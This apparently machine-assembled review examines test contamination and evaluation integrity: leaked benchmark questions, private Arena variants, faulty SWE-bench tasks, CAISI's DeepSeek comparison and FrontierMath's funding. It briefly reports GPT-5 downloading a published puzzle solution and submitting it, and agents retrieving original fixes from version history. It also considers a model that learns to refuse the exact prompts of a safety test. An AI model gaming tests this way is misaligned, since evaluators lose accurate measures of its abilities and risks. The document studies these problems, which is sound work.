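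Scale AI had a commercial interest in the result, since its private leaderboards look more valuable if public tests have leaked. It also gave GSM1k a page on its leaderboard site. Still, there is no obvious sign that it favored its customers. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* lists Cohere as a customer, and Cohere's Command model had one of the largest drops, at 6.5 points.

The company kept GSM1k private and promised to release it by June 2025. It sent the questions to commercial models through their APIs, trusting the developers not to train on them. By June 2024 the top models were reporting more than 95% on GSM8K, so neither test can distinguish between today's leading models. GSM1k is now mostly useful as an example of how to check a public test and what the check costs.

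### Leaking questions on purpose

With GSM1k, researchers knew which questions had not leaked but could only guess which had. Other researchers insert test questions into the training data themselves, in known numbers of copies, and leave some out for comparison.

In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) trained models from scratch on data that included questions and answers from seven multiple-choice benchmarks. They repeated some questions 4 times and others 12, 36 or 144 times, and left another 10,000 out of the training data. The table gives the share of questions each model got right. Model size is the number of parameters, which are the numbers adjusted during training.

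| Model size | Never seen | 4 copies | 12 copies | 36 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42% | 48% | 57% | 81% | 96% |
| 774 million | 49% | 65% | 81% | 93% | 96% |
| 1.6 billion | 52% | 68% | 82% | 92% | 95% |

Four copies raised the largest model's score by 16 points. Developers could easily miss a leak this small, because one copy of 10,000 questions would make up about 0.003% of the 774-million-parameter model's training text.

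The models in the table trained on about 20 tokens, or word fragments, per parameter, the ratio recommended in 2022. Developers now use far more text, which weakens the effect. Twelve copies gave the smallest model 18 extra points at twice the recommended ratio, but no detectable advantage at fifteen times the recommended ratio. In another run, Bordt and colleagues inserted all the copies early and then continued training on fresh text. After another five times the recommended amount of text, even 144 copies made no difference. When they reused the same text instead, some of the advantage remained.

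The training method partly explains the forgetting. At each step, a common algorithm shrinks the model's existing weights slightly, multiplying them by 1 − γλ, where γ is the learning rate and λ is a setting called weight decay. After many steps, the surviving share of an old update is the product of these factors, roughly exp(−λ × the sum of the learning rates). Measured forgetting was faster than this formula predicts. By this calculation, Llama 3 405B, a large model that Meta released in 2024, has probably forgotten the first tenth of its training data. This is only an estimate, because an old update can also influence later ones before it fades.

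Larger models also forget leaked test questions. Bordt and colleagues inserted four copies of several benchmarks into the training data of OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and its accuracy on them rose by an average of 17 points. After 13% of the remaining training, 87% of that gain had disappeared. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment in newer models of up to 2.7 billion parameters and again found that the effect grew with repetition and could fade. *Hubble* (2025) reports the same dilution in a comparison that includes 8-billion-parameter models and up to 500 billion training tokens.

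Leaks may still matter even when a developer has plenty of data, because forgetting is strongest for questions that appear early in training and then never again. Bordt and colleagues found the most overfitting on questions spread evenly through training, and questions from a popular benchmark that many websites have copied would probably be spread this way.

Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025), in *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, found the same in machine translation. About 10% of their test examples were already in the public training data, so they had to remove those first. They then inserted test sentences with their reference translations into the training data, which raised scores by up to 30 BLEU points in a model with 8 billion parameters and by about 9 in one with 1 billion. BLEU measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100. Copies concentrated early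 in training caused a spike in scores that partly wore off, while copies spread evenly through training left the largest inflation at the end.

Inserting only the original sentences, or only the translations, had small and inconsistent effects. This is somewhat reassuring for an evaluator that sends questions through an API but keeps the answer key, as long as the developer doesn't fill in the answers. It also supports publishing questions without answers, as GAIA did.

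Modern tests often ask for a full solution instead of a multiple-choice answer. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained models of 34 to 344 million parameters on web text that contained between zero and 3,162 copies of the MATH test's 5,000 problems. Up to ten copies made little difference to the scores, but around 100 copies raised them to near the maximum. The models had learned only the exact text. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, performance fell to that of models that had never seen the test, which could solve almost none of the problems.

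Long solutions are harder to recite because one wrong token can lead the model away from the memorised text. If a model has a 99% chance of staying on that text at each token, it will complete a 100-token solution 37% of the time and a 400-token solution less than 2% of the time. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random, lowers the chance at each token. Schaeffer and colleagues found that raising it from 0 to 1 could cut the scores of heavily contaminated models by a factor of 40, to about the level of clean models. An evaluator that controls the temperature could therefore check for memorised answers with little extra effort.

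Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) cite this study in *Double Blind Evals* to argue for testing models cryptographically, so that neither side sees the other's secrets. They correctly report Schaeffer and colleagues' finding that score inflation grows with the amount of contamination and with model size. But models this small could hardly solve a MATH problem they hadn't seen, so the study doesn't show how much a leak adds to the score of a model that could already solve most of the test.

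The effect of a leaked test on a model's scores can seem to fade and then return. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) trained existing models of 0.5 to 4 billion parameters on 25 billion more tokens. For the contaminated models, they put five copies of the GSM8K test and of MBPP, a programming test, near the start. By the end, these models had almost no advantage over clean ones. The researchers then trained both groups further on similar problems that were not from the tests. The advantage returned, at two to four points in nearly every case.

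After fine-tuning on worked solutions, the contaminated models were ahead only on the leaked tests. After reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, they were also slightly ahead on tests that had not leaked, so part of their gain may have been real. Kocyigit and Yildirim compared single training runs, and by their formula a model scoring near 50% on GSM8K has a margin of error of almost four points either way. Any one gap could be luck, so their conclusion depends on the gap appearing across models and tasks. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) uses a better design, with five pairs of clean and contaminated runs, but on a model of only 160 million parameters.

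Schaeffer and colleagues also tried fine-tuning. In models that had seen more than ten copies, fine-tuning made the test solutions harder for the model to predict, apparently because it overwrote memorised text. The two studies may not conflict, because five copies is below the level at which fine-tuning started to have this effect, and because Schaeffer and colleagues measured how well the model predicted the solution text, while the other study measured correct answers.

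### Scores and rankings

If every model has seen a test about equally often, all the scores rise and the ranking stays the same. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, looked for changes in ranking by comparing models' answers to original questions with their answers to paraphrases. They first checked the method on versions of Llama 2 that other researchers had deliberately contaminated. Training on the test questions made the gap between scores on originals and paraphrases 18.7 points larger than in the clean model. Two control models that had seen only legitimate training questions showed no such increase.

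They then compared 47 public models on four benchmarks. Replacing the original questions with paraphrases hardly changed the ranking. The rank correlation was 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. The method can detect contamination, as one deliberately contaminated model fell 17 places on GSM8K when scored on paraphrases. In a simulation, leaks had to give half the models an advantage of about 16 points on half the questions before the ranking changed much.

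Testing with paraphrased questions misses some leaks. A model that had trained on the paraphrases passed the check, and only newly written questions exposed it. *CleanScore* (2026), which audits models against a private bank of control questions, also reports that rewording misses a substantial share of planted contamination. The 47 models date from around the time of GSM1k, so the finding may not hold for newer models whose developers differ more in how they train.

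Customers choosing between models mostly need the ranking, but safety researchers often need the score itself, for instance to decide whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. If a test of dangerous knowledge leaked, the score would make a model look more dangerous than it is. The worse mistake is for a model to look safer than it is, which would happen if it had learned to refuse the exact prompts in a test like AILuminate.

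### A simulation of two data companies

Keeping the questions secret does not make the grader impartial. In *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, Bansal and Maini simulated two companies that each sell training data and also grade models, as Scale AI does. They assumed that both companies act honestly and tell their clients nothing about the test, and examined whether a company would still favour models trained on its own data.

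GPT-4o played the staff of one company, Alpha, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet played the staff of the other, Beta. The two had almost the same rating on Chatbot Arena at the time, so neither company had clearly better staff. The simulation had four steps:

1. Alpha and Beta each wrote answers to the same 10,000 instructions.
2. Bansal and Maini fine-tuned Model A on Alpha's answers and Model B on Beta's.
3. Both models answered 805 new queries.
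4. Alpha and Beta each compared the two answers to every query and chose the better one.

| Grader | Preferred Model A | Preferred Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha (GPT-4o) | 407 (50.7%) | 396 (49.3%) |
| Beta (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 314 (39.1%) | 489 (60.9%) |

Each row adds up to 803, so two queries are missing without explanation, but that is too few to matter. The two graders' preferences for Model A differ by 11.6 points, more than four standard errors, so the choice of queries is unlikely to explain the difference.

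Bansal and Maini measure a grader's self-bias as the extra votes it gives its own client's model, compared with the other grader, divided by all the votes that model received from both. For Alpha this is (407 − 314) / (407 + 314), or 12.9%. For Beta it is (489 − 396) / (489 + 396), or 10.5%. Alpha's percentage is higher only because Model A received fewer votes in total than Model B. The numerator is 93 in both cases because there are only two models to choose from, so whenever Alpha votes for Model A and Beta doesn't, Beta has voted for Model B and Alpha hasn't. The difference between the percentages therefore can't come from differences in how the two graders judge, which Bansal and Maini suggest as a possible explanation.

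For the same reason, the formula can't show which grader is biased. If an impartial grader would have split its votes evenly, nearly all the bias is Beta's. If it would have chosen Model B 61% of the time, Beta is impartial and all the bias is Alpha's. Alpha's votes are so close to even that it could easily have been choosing at random. There was no neutral third grader to help tell these cases apart.

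Bansal and Maini also turned the votes into Elo ratings, a chess system in which the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often each will win. Alpha's votes put Model A at 1003 and Model B at 996, while Beta's put them at 959 and 1040. Each model's rating therefore moves by 44 points when the grader changes, which is the "ELO difference of 44" that Bansal and Maini highlight. The gap between the models changes by twice as much, from 7 points in Model A's favour to 81 in Model B's. On a crowded leaderboard, a shift of that size could move a model several places.

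The simulation is weak evidence about human annotators. GPT-4o applies the same preferences to every answer it writes or grades, whereas a company employs many people with different preferences, some of which would cancel out. The company's written guidelines might make those preferences more alike. Bansal and Maini tested only one pair of graders and one pair of models, so their results don't show how large the effect usually is. The problem also arises only when grading requires judgment. On GSM1k, a program grades each answer by comparing two numbers, so it doesn't matter whose staff wrote the training data.

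A better experiment would train a separate model on data from each of several companies' real annotators. Those annotators, and outsiders who had worked for none of the companies, would then grade every model without knowing which was which. If annotators gave higher marks to models trained on their own company's data than the outsiders did, that would be direct evidence of bias.

### Harms with and without experimental support

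Experiments provide good evidence that leaking test questions together with their answers inflates scores. The size of the inflation in commercial models is unknown, because outsiders don't know how much leaked test data those models were trained on, and the experiments only used models with up to about 8 billion parameters. The evidence that leaks cause models to be ranked in the wrong order is much weaker, and it depends on some developers' models having seen far more of the test than others.

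None of these experiments used a safety benchmark, and none compared a public test with a private one over time. A benchmark's owner could easily make that comparison by publishing a random half of a new test and keeping the rest secret. The halves would be about equally hard, so if later models did better on the public half, publication would be the likely cause. *LeakScale* (2026) uses a similar idea in the laboratory, exposing one half of a benchmark to one version of a model and the other half to a second version.

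The only experiment on private grading simulated a pair of graders. A separate training experiment with Arena's data concerns a different harm, the advantage developers gain from an evaluator's data. No experiment has tested whether payment changes the scores AI evaluators give, or whether clients influence which risks evaluators measure. The closest evidence on payment is the trial with pollution auditors in Gujarat.

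No one has tested experimentally whether errors last longer in secret tests either, but Schaeffer and colleagues came across a suggestive case. While scoring their models, they noticed that a widely used open-source testing program marked about 30% of MATH's own reference solutions as wrong. They were able to report the bug and help fix it because the program, the questions and the answers were all public.

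## Scores on public and private tests in actual use

Outside the laboratory, researchers have to use published scores to infer why a model does better on one test than another. A model that does well on a public test and badly on a secret one may have memorised the public questions, but the secret test may also be harder or measure a different skill. Most of the evidence comes from three cases: disputes over Arena's leaderboard, a coding benchmark that OpenAI abandoned and a US government test of a Chinese model.

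### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Arena's visitors write new prompts every day, so its questions are hard to leak in advance. The results of unreleased models are private. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) investigated how often developers tested such models and what they gained from it. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, a developer whose own models compete on Arena, and they began the study because one of those models seemed to appear in too few battles (Arena's term for paired comparisons).

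Between January and March 2025, the researchers used an automated crawler to collect about 5,800 battles, recording which models took part and how they answered questions about their identity. Unreleased models appear under code names, and these answers helped to link them to a developer. However, a model trained on another company's outputs may name the wrong maker, and the method misses any model that did not appear in the collected battles. On the main leaderboard, the researchers counted ten private variants from Google and 27 from Meta. Meta tested its 27 in March, shortly before it released Llama 4, and had another 16 on the vision leaderboard. The researchers found no private variants from academic labs.

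Arena did not dispute the figure of 27 variants in its reply. It said that any developer could test as many variants as Arena had room for, and that its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. It also promised to state explicitly that developers may test several variants, which suggests that the published rules hadn't made this clear. By Arena's count, it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. However, Cohere had never tested a model privately before the study, and at least some of the nine were part of the study.

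The two sides disagree most about how much private testing helps. Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every AI model i a strength πᵢ and assumes that it beats model j with probability πᵢ/(πᵢ + πⱼ). On the published scale, a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. Singh and colleagues simulated the gain from publishing only the best result, but their paper gives it as about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. Arena objected that the simulated gain depended on how much variation the researchers had chosen to include. It estimated the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

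Arena's figure is reasonable if the variants differ only by luck. A score based on 3,000 votes between evenly matched models has a standard error of about six points, so the luckiest of 50 equally good variants would score about 14 points too high on average, and new votes after release would gradually remove that advantage. But real variants also differ in how much Arena's visitors like them. A developer that can see the results will pick the one visitors like best, and more votes won't remove that gain. Arena regards the gain as genuine, since "a good benchmark should help people find the best model". Singh and colleagues see it as a distortion, because a competitor that enters only one model can't choose among variants, and the variant voters like best may be no better at anything else.

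Llama 4 gives some support to the second view. The version that ranked second on the leaderboard in April 2025 was an experimental one tuned for conversation, not the one Meta had released to the public. The public version ranked far lower when Arena tested it.

Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B without telling Arena that they were the same. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between them. Arena correctly replied that the margins of error, about 20 points either way, overlapped. The difference must be due to chance because the models were identical, but a developer could still keep the higher score. Two different versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B scored 1097 and 1059, a gap of slightly more than two standard errors, with nine models between them.

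Arena promised to label a new model's score "provisional" until the model had collected 2,000 votes after release, but only if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to go further by publishing every score permanently and capping private variants at, for example, three at a time. Arena's April 2026 policy still lets developers withdraw scores. The software developer Simon Willison complained that Arena's first public responses had skipped over this selective publication, which he considered the paper's most interesting point.

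### Who gets Arena's data

Private testing also gives developers more of the visitors' prompts. Cohere collected 5.9% of the prompts with one variant on the site and 19.4% with three. Singh and colleagues estimate, from the number of battles each company's models had played, that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%. The 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%, and another 41 models that the researchers class as fully open-source received 8.9%.

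Arena disputed a similar figure, 8.8%, for the share of data that went to open models, and said the correct share was 40.9%. The researchers' two open categories add up to 38.6%, so the two sides nearly agree when they count the same models. The disparity is also smaller per model. By the researchers' figures, the average closed model received about 1.4 times as much data as the average open-weight model.

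The differences between individual models were much larger. On their busiest days, models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of battles, while no model from the startup Reka exceeded 3.3%. Arena says it shows the best models more often to improve the experience for visitors. This is sensible for a website, but it gives the most data to developers that are already ahead.

Old prompts help predict new ones because visitors repeat themselves. Of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% came back word for word in January, or 9% counting near-copies. Some of the repeats were probably greetings and popular puzzles. A live test can therefore be contaminated too, although less than a fixed one.

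Singh and colleagues measured how training on Arena data affects scores by fine-tuning three copies of a Cohere model with 7 billion parameters. The copies trained for the same number of steps, with Arena data making up 0%, 30% or 70% of the mix. GPT-4o compared each copy's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts taken from Arena. The copies won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the comparisons, respectively. The widely quoted gain of 112% is the relative increase from 23.5% to 49.9%, which is a rise of 26.4 percentage points. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the three copies scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%.

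Arena replied that the experiment isn't evidence about its leaderboard, because ArenaHard is a fixed test with an AI judge instead of human voters. Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's. But that correlation describes existing models and doesn't guarantee that people would favor the results of this training as much as GPT-4o did. The experiment also had no control group trained on ordinary conversations from other sources, so the gain may partly come from training on conversation in general. The flat MMLU scores don't rule this out, since a model can get better at conversation without learning more facts. Still, the data clearly helped on prompts like Arena's, and some developers get far more of it than others.

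The researchers also raised a problem with how Arena retires models. It had almost stopped showing 205 of 243 public models, though its code listed only 47 as retired. This affected 88–89% of open models and 80% of closed ones. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that conditions stay the same, but the mix of prompts changes. Russian prompts, for example, rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A retired model keeps the score it earned on older prompts. In a simulation with four models, retiring one halfway through changed the order of the others. Arena agreed to mark retired models clearly. Singh and colleagues kept their findings on private testing, data and retirement when they presented the paper at NeurIPS later in 2025.

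### Why OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench is a coding benchmark from 2023 made of real bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a bug report and the code from before the fix, and writes its own fix. The model's fix succeeds if it doesn't break anything else and passes the tests that the project's programmers wrote for the original fix, which the model can't see. In 2024 OpenAI paid for a review of 1,699 tasks, with three engineers checking each, and published the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Developers soon quoted SWE-bench Verified scores in most major model releases.

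On 23 February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and urged other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives faulty tasks and contamination as the reasons. The company audited 138 tasks that its o3 model failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%).

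Most of the faults were in the tests. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that the bug report didn't. One task's tests used a function named `get_annotation`, a name that appeared nowhere in the report, so a correct repair that used any other name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. For instance, a task about one bug in a mathematics library had tests for three bugs. OpenAI picked the 138 tasks because a model had trouble with them, so 59.4% is not the fault rate for the whole benchmark, but the 82 faulty tasks mean that at least 16% of the 500 are faulty.

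OpenAI first suspected contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its staff considered almost impossible. The tests for one of these required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the bug report didn't mention. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django, the web framework with the bug, had added such a parameter around version 4.1.

The company then used GPT-5 to prompt GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every task. It gave GPT-5 the answers and up to 15 turns to elicit memorized material, and separately checked for cases where GPT-5 had revealed too much. All three models reproduced some of the repairs or task descriptions. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced exact details of both the description and the repair when given only a task's identification number.

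These examples are convincing evidence that the models had seen some of the material. They don't show how much this raised the models' scores, because OpenAI didn't say what share of tasks each model remembered. The 31 suspicious tasks are worth 6.2 points, about the same as the rise in the best published score over the preceding six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. But GPT-5.2 may have solved some of them by guessing well, and earlier models may have solved some too. OpenAI also found that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen, but that could be partly because well-known bugs are easier to remember and easier to fix.

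Keeping the benchmark secret would have helped only a little. It would have stopped models from learning the identification numbers, but not the code. The repairs were on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, before anyone turned them into test questions, and developers train models on code from GitHub. To prevent this kind of contamination, an owner needs questions whose answers have never been published.

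OpenAI also had an interest in the outcome, since Anthropic held the top score at the time. But the tasks are public, so anyone can inspect the faulty tests without relying on OpenAI. People had earlier discovered that agents could find the original fix in a project's version history. According to NIST, public records of the models' attempts let users assess how much this loophole had affected the leaderboard.

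### The replacement and its faults

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. When it questioned models about that benchmark, it found fewer and milder cases of contamination, and no model could recite a complete fix. Scale AI built SWE-bench Pro, with 731 public tasks in four programming languages and others from private code. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, also moved its dashboard to the benchmark, as it explains in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

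The best score on SWE-bench Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI carried out another audit. An automated screen flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher reviewed these and judged 200 of them broken, while human engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* puts the overall share of broken tasks at about 30% and retracts its earlier advice to use the benchmark. The engineers reviewed only the flagged tasks, so the true share could be higher.

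If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and no broken one would score 70%. A score of 80.3% must therefore include at least ten points from broken tasks. Some of these have tests so lax that an incomplete fix passes, which the engineers named as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark. In other cases, the models may have guessed or remembered an unstated requirement. Faults can raise a score as well as lower it, which matters for safety because OpenAI uses coding results when it decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities.

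OpenAI's figures cover only the public tasks. Scale AI drew the private tasks from code histories in much the same way, so those tasks probably have similar faults, but outsiders can't check.

### CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro

SWE-bench Verified also appears in a published contrast between scores on public and secret tests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tests AI models for the US government. In April 2026 it ran nine benchmarks on DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and concluded that the model was about eight months behind the leading American models (CAISI, 2026).

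The table shows six of the nine benchmarks. On the other three, all in mathematics, every model scored at least 90%. The last column compares GPT-5.5's odds of success with DeepSeek's. A model's odds are the share of tasks it solved divided by the share it failed.

| Benchmark | Access | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | Public | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% | 1.5 |
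| FrontierScience (science) | Public | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% | 1.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | Public | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% | 2.7 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | Public | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% | 5.2 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (puzzles) | Semi-private | 79% | 63% | not reported | 46% | 4.4 |
| PortBench (coding) | Non-public | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% | 4.5 |

DeepSeek trailed GPT-5.5 by seven points on SWE-bench Verified, the public coding test, and by 34 points on the private one. An obvious possible explanation is that DeepSeek had trained on the public test.

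CAISI combined the results with item response theory, a method for designing and scoring exams. The method gives each model i an ability θᵢ and each question j a difficulty δⱼ. The chance of a correct answer is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), so a model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance. CAISI fit the abilities and difficulties to all the results together, weighted the five subjects equally, and reported abilities on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of success on a given question are about 14 times DeepSeek's. On a question that DeepSeek has a 50% chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed 93% of the time.

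This system describes each model's ability with a single number, so the odds ratio between two models should be the same on every question. The ratios in the table range from 1.3 to 5.2. Averaging easy and hard questions together distorts them somewhat, but one number evidently doesn't capture all the ways these models differ. Contamination is one of several possible explanations.

### Other explanations for the gap

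Gaps in percentage points shrink as scores approach 100%, but that can't be the whole explanation, because odds ratios largely correct for this and the discrepancy remains. Faulty tasks are a more likely explanation, because they lower the highest possible score. If all 82 tasks that OpenAI found faulty were impossible, the highest honest score on SWE-bench Verified would be 83.6%. GPT-5.5 would then have solved 97% of the possible tasks and DeepSeek 89%, and the odds ratio would rise from 1.5 to about 4, close to the ratio on PortBench. This probably overstates the effect, since Anthropic's Mythos Preview later scored 89.6% in CAISI's tests. With a ceiling of 90%, the ratio would be about 2. Faulty tasks could therefore account for anything from a little of the discrepancy to nearly all of it.

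GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, is the best evidence against an explanation specific to DeepSeek. It scored within three points of DeepSeek on all five tests for which the table has scores for both models. If heavy training on leaked questions produced DeepSeek's pattern, something similar must have happened at OpenAI. That is possible, since OpenAI found contamination in GPT-5.2. But contamination can explain the narrow gap on SWE-bench Verified only if it helped DeepSeek more than GPT-5.5. A simpler explanation is that weaker models do fairly well on SWE-bench Verified and poorly on PortBench.

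The two coding tests also measure different skills. In PortBench, a model rewrites a command-line tool in another programming language, while in SWE-bench Verified it repairs bugs in existing Python code. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026), Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Verified (87.1% to 81.0%) but lower on PortBench (60.7% to 78.0%). Both models are American, so this reversal isn't evidence that Chinese models were contaminated. CAISI also didn't match the two tests for difficulty, whereas GSM1k was designed to be as hard as the public test it was compared with.

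Large gaps also appear on public tests. CAISI built CTF-Archive-Diamond from 285 hacking puzzles on a platform that Arizona State University developed, and DeepSeek did no better on it than on the secret tests. Models can sometimes find solutions to such puzzles online, and on a different set CAISI caught GPT-5 downloading a published solution and submitting its answer. DeepSeek's score of 32% is less certain than the other scores because CAISI tested the model on only some of the puzzles and estimated its results on the rest with an item response model.

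A stronger example came in July from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute. It used ExploitBench, a public set of 41 real flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser. The best models ran their own code on the target in an average of 20 tasks, while Kimi K3, a Chinese model, did so in none. A public test can therefore show large differences between models if it is hard enough. This doesn't rule out contamination on SWE-bench Verified, because publishing questions helps only the models that train on them.

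CAISI's test setup may have put DeepSeek at a disadvantage. All the models used the same general-purpose agent program, with fixed limits on how much text they could process, whereas developers usually report scores from software tuned to their own models. CAISI checked its setup by reproducing DeepSeek's own score on GPQA Diamond, but that is a multiple-choice test, so the match is little evidence of how the setup affects long coding tasks. But DeepSeek also did badly on ARC-AGI-2, whose puzzles don't depend on coding tools, so the setup probably can't explain the entire gap.

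### What outsiders can check

CAISI's main defence is that it fixed its benchmarks in advance rather than choosing them by their results. This is a real safeguard, and the full table includes the tests on which DeepSeek did well. But a set fixed in advance can still be unbalanced. ARC-AGI-2 and CTF-Archive-Diamond were each the only current test in their subject. If only the nine current benchmarks counted, those two and PortBench, the three on which DeepSeek did worst, would carry half the total weight.

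Other estimates of the lag are shorter. Epoch AI found that, on its own index, the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. CAISI reads DeepSeek's published scores as a claim to match models that were two months old. But DeepSeek's technical paper puts the lag at three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026). DeepSeek and CAISI therefore disagree less than CAISI's comparison suggests.

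In July CAISI found much the same pattern in GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model scored 75.3% on SWE-bench Verified and 41.7% on PortBench. CAISI judged it as capable as GPT-5.2, which was released six months earlier. The current benchmarks did not include ARC-AGI-2, so the change in the gap from eight months to six may partly reflect the choice of tests.

CAISI calls PortBench uncontaminated, which is easy to believe for the Chinese models because CAISI ran them on its own servers. It used cloud services to reach the American models, according to the July assessment, so their developers had more opportunity to see the questions. There is no sign that any of these developers trained on PortBench, and agreements with CAISI may forbid it, but any leak would have favoured the American models. CAISI also belongs to the Commerce Department, which administers controls on exporting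 AI chips to China, so it isn't a disinterested judge of whether the United States is ahead.

Outsiders can download DeepSeek's model and repeat the public tests, but they can't run PortBench or check it for faults like those OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified. In May CAISI promised an in-depth description of PortBench, but by July it had added only that a model's score is the highest percentage of hidden test cases its rewritten tool passes. NIST itself advises evaluators to share transcripts where possible, and notes that publishing a representative subset of tasks lets others look for problems while the rest stay secret.

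## FrontierMath: a private benchmark owned by a company it tests

OpenAI owns most of the problems in FrontierMath, Epoch AI's secret mathematics benchmark, and competes on them with other developers. Outsiders know much about this arrangement because Epoch AI explained the terms after contributors complained.

Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) announced *FrontierMath* on behalf of Epoch AI on 8 November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians helped write the problems, which typically take a specialist hours or days to solve. Each problem had to be new, with an answer that a program could check and that a model had less than a 1% chance of guessing. None of the six leading models tested solved more than 2% of the problems.

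The first 300 problems, known as Tiers 1–3, range from undergraduate level to exploratory problems for advanced graduate students. In 2025 Epoch AI added Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level problems. It published ten problems from Tiers 1–3 and two from Tier 4 as samples, and scored models on the remaining 290 and 48.

### What OpenAI bought

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains who holds which rights. OpenAI commissioned and owns the first 300 problems, and provided money and technical expertise. Epoch AI may test any company's models on the problems and publish the scores. But it may not share the questions or answers with anyone else without OpenAI's written permission, so an outside auditor would need the consent of a company whose own models are tested on them.

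OpenAI could read all the problems and most of the solutions. For a holdout set of 50 randomly chosen problems, it would receive only the questions. OpenAI later paid for harder problems as well.

### What the contributors knew

On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had scored 25.2% on FrontierMath. Epoch AI had just added a sentence to its FrontierMath paper thanking OpenAI for its support, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Epoch did not mention there that OpenAI owned the problems or could read the answers.

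The following month, a contractor who had worked on the benchmark objected in a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. Epoch AI had asked the mathematicians to sign confidentiality agreements and to keep the problems out of emails and online editors. Many of them did not know that an AI company would receive their work.

Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, apologised in a reply. He wrote that the contract had "specifically prevented us from disclosing information about the funding source" and about OpenAI's access to the data. Epoch AI said in its later statement that it had needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement publicly. It had asked before the November announcement but received permission only shortly before the o3 launch. However, the contract had never stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was sponsoring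 the work.

The two accounts are compatible if "the funding source" means OpenAI by name. Besiroglu had already admitted that Epoch AI told some of the mathematicians that an AI lab was funding the work, without naming it, and failed to tell the rest. But his first account made the contract sound like the main obstacle. The later one shows that Epoch AI could have told all of them an AI lab was paying, which was the fact most likely to affect their decision. A mathematician who did not want to help AI developers would have cared less about which developer it was.

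Epoch AI's description of the holdout set also changed. Besiroglu described a set "unseen" by OpenAI that allowed independent checks. Around the same time, Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, wrote that Epoch AI was still developing the set, and bruce, an Effective Altruism Forum user, pointed out that it did not exist yet. The later statement revealed that OpenAI would see the set's questions. So when OpenAI announced o3's score, Epoch AI could not check it on problems that were new to OpenAI. Glazer believed the score was genuine but said that Epoch AI could not vouch for it.

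OpenAI had promised not to train on the problems, but only verbally. Several readers of the LessWrong post asked for a written promise, and one of the contributing mathematicians replied that it would be hard to check whether OpenAI had kept it.

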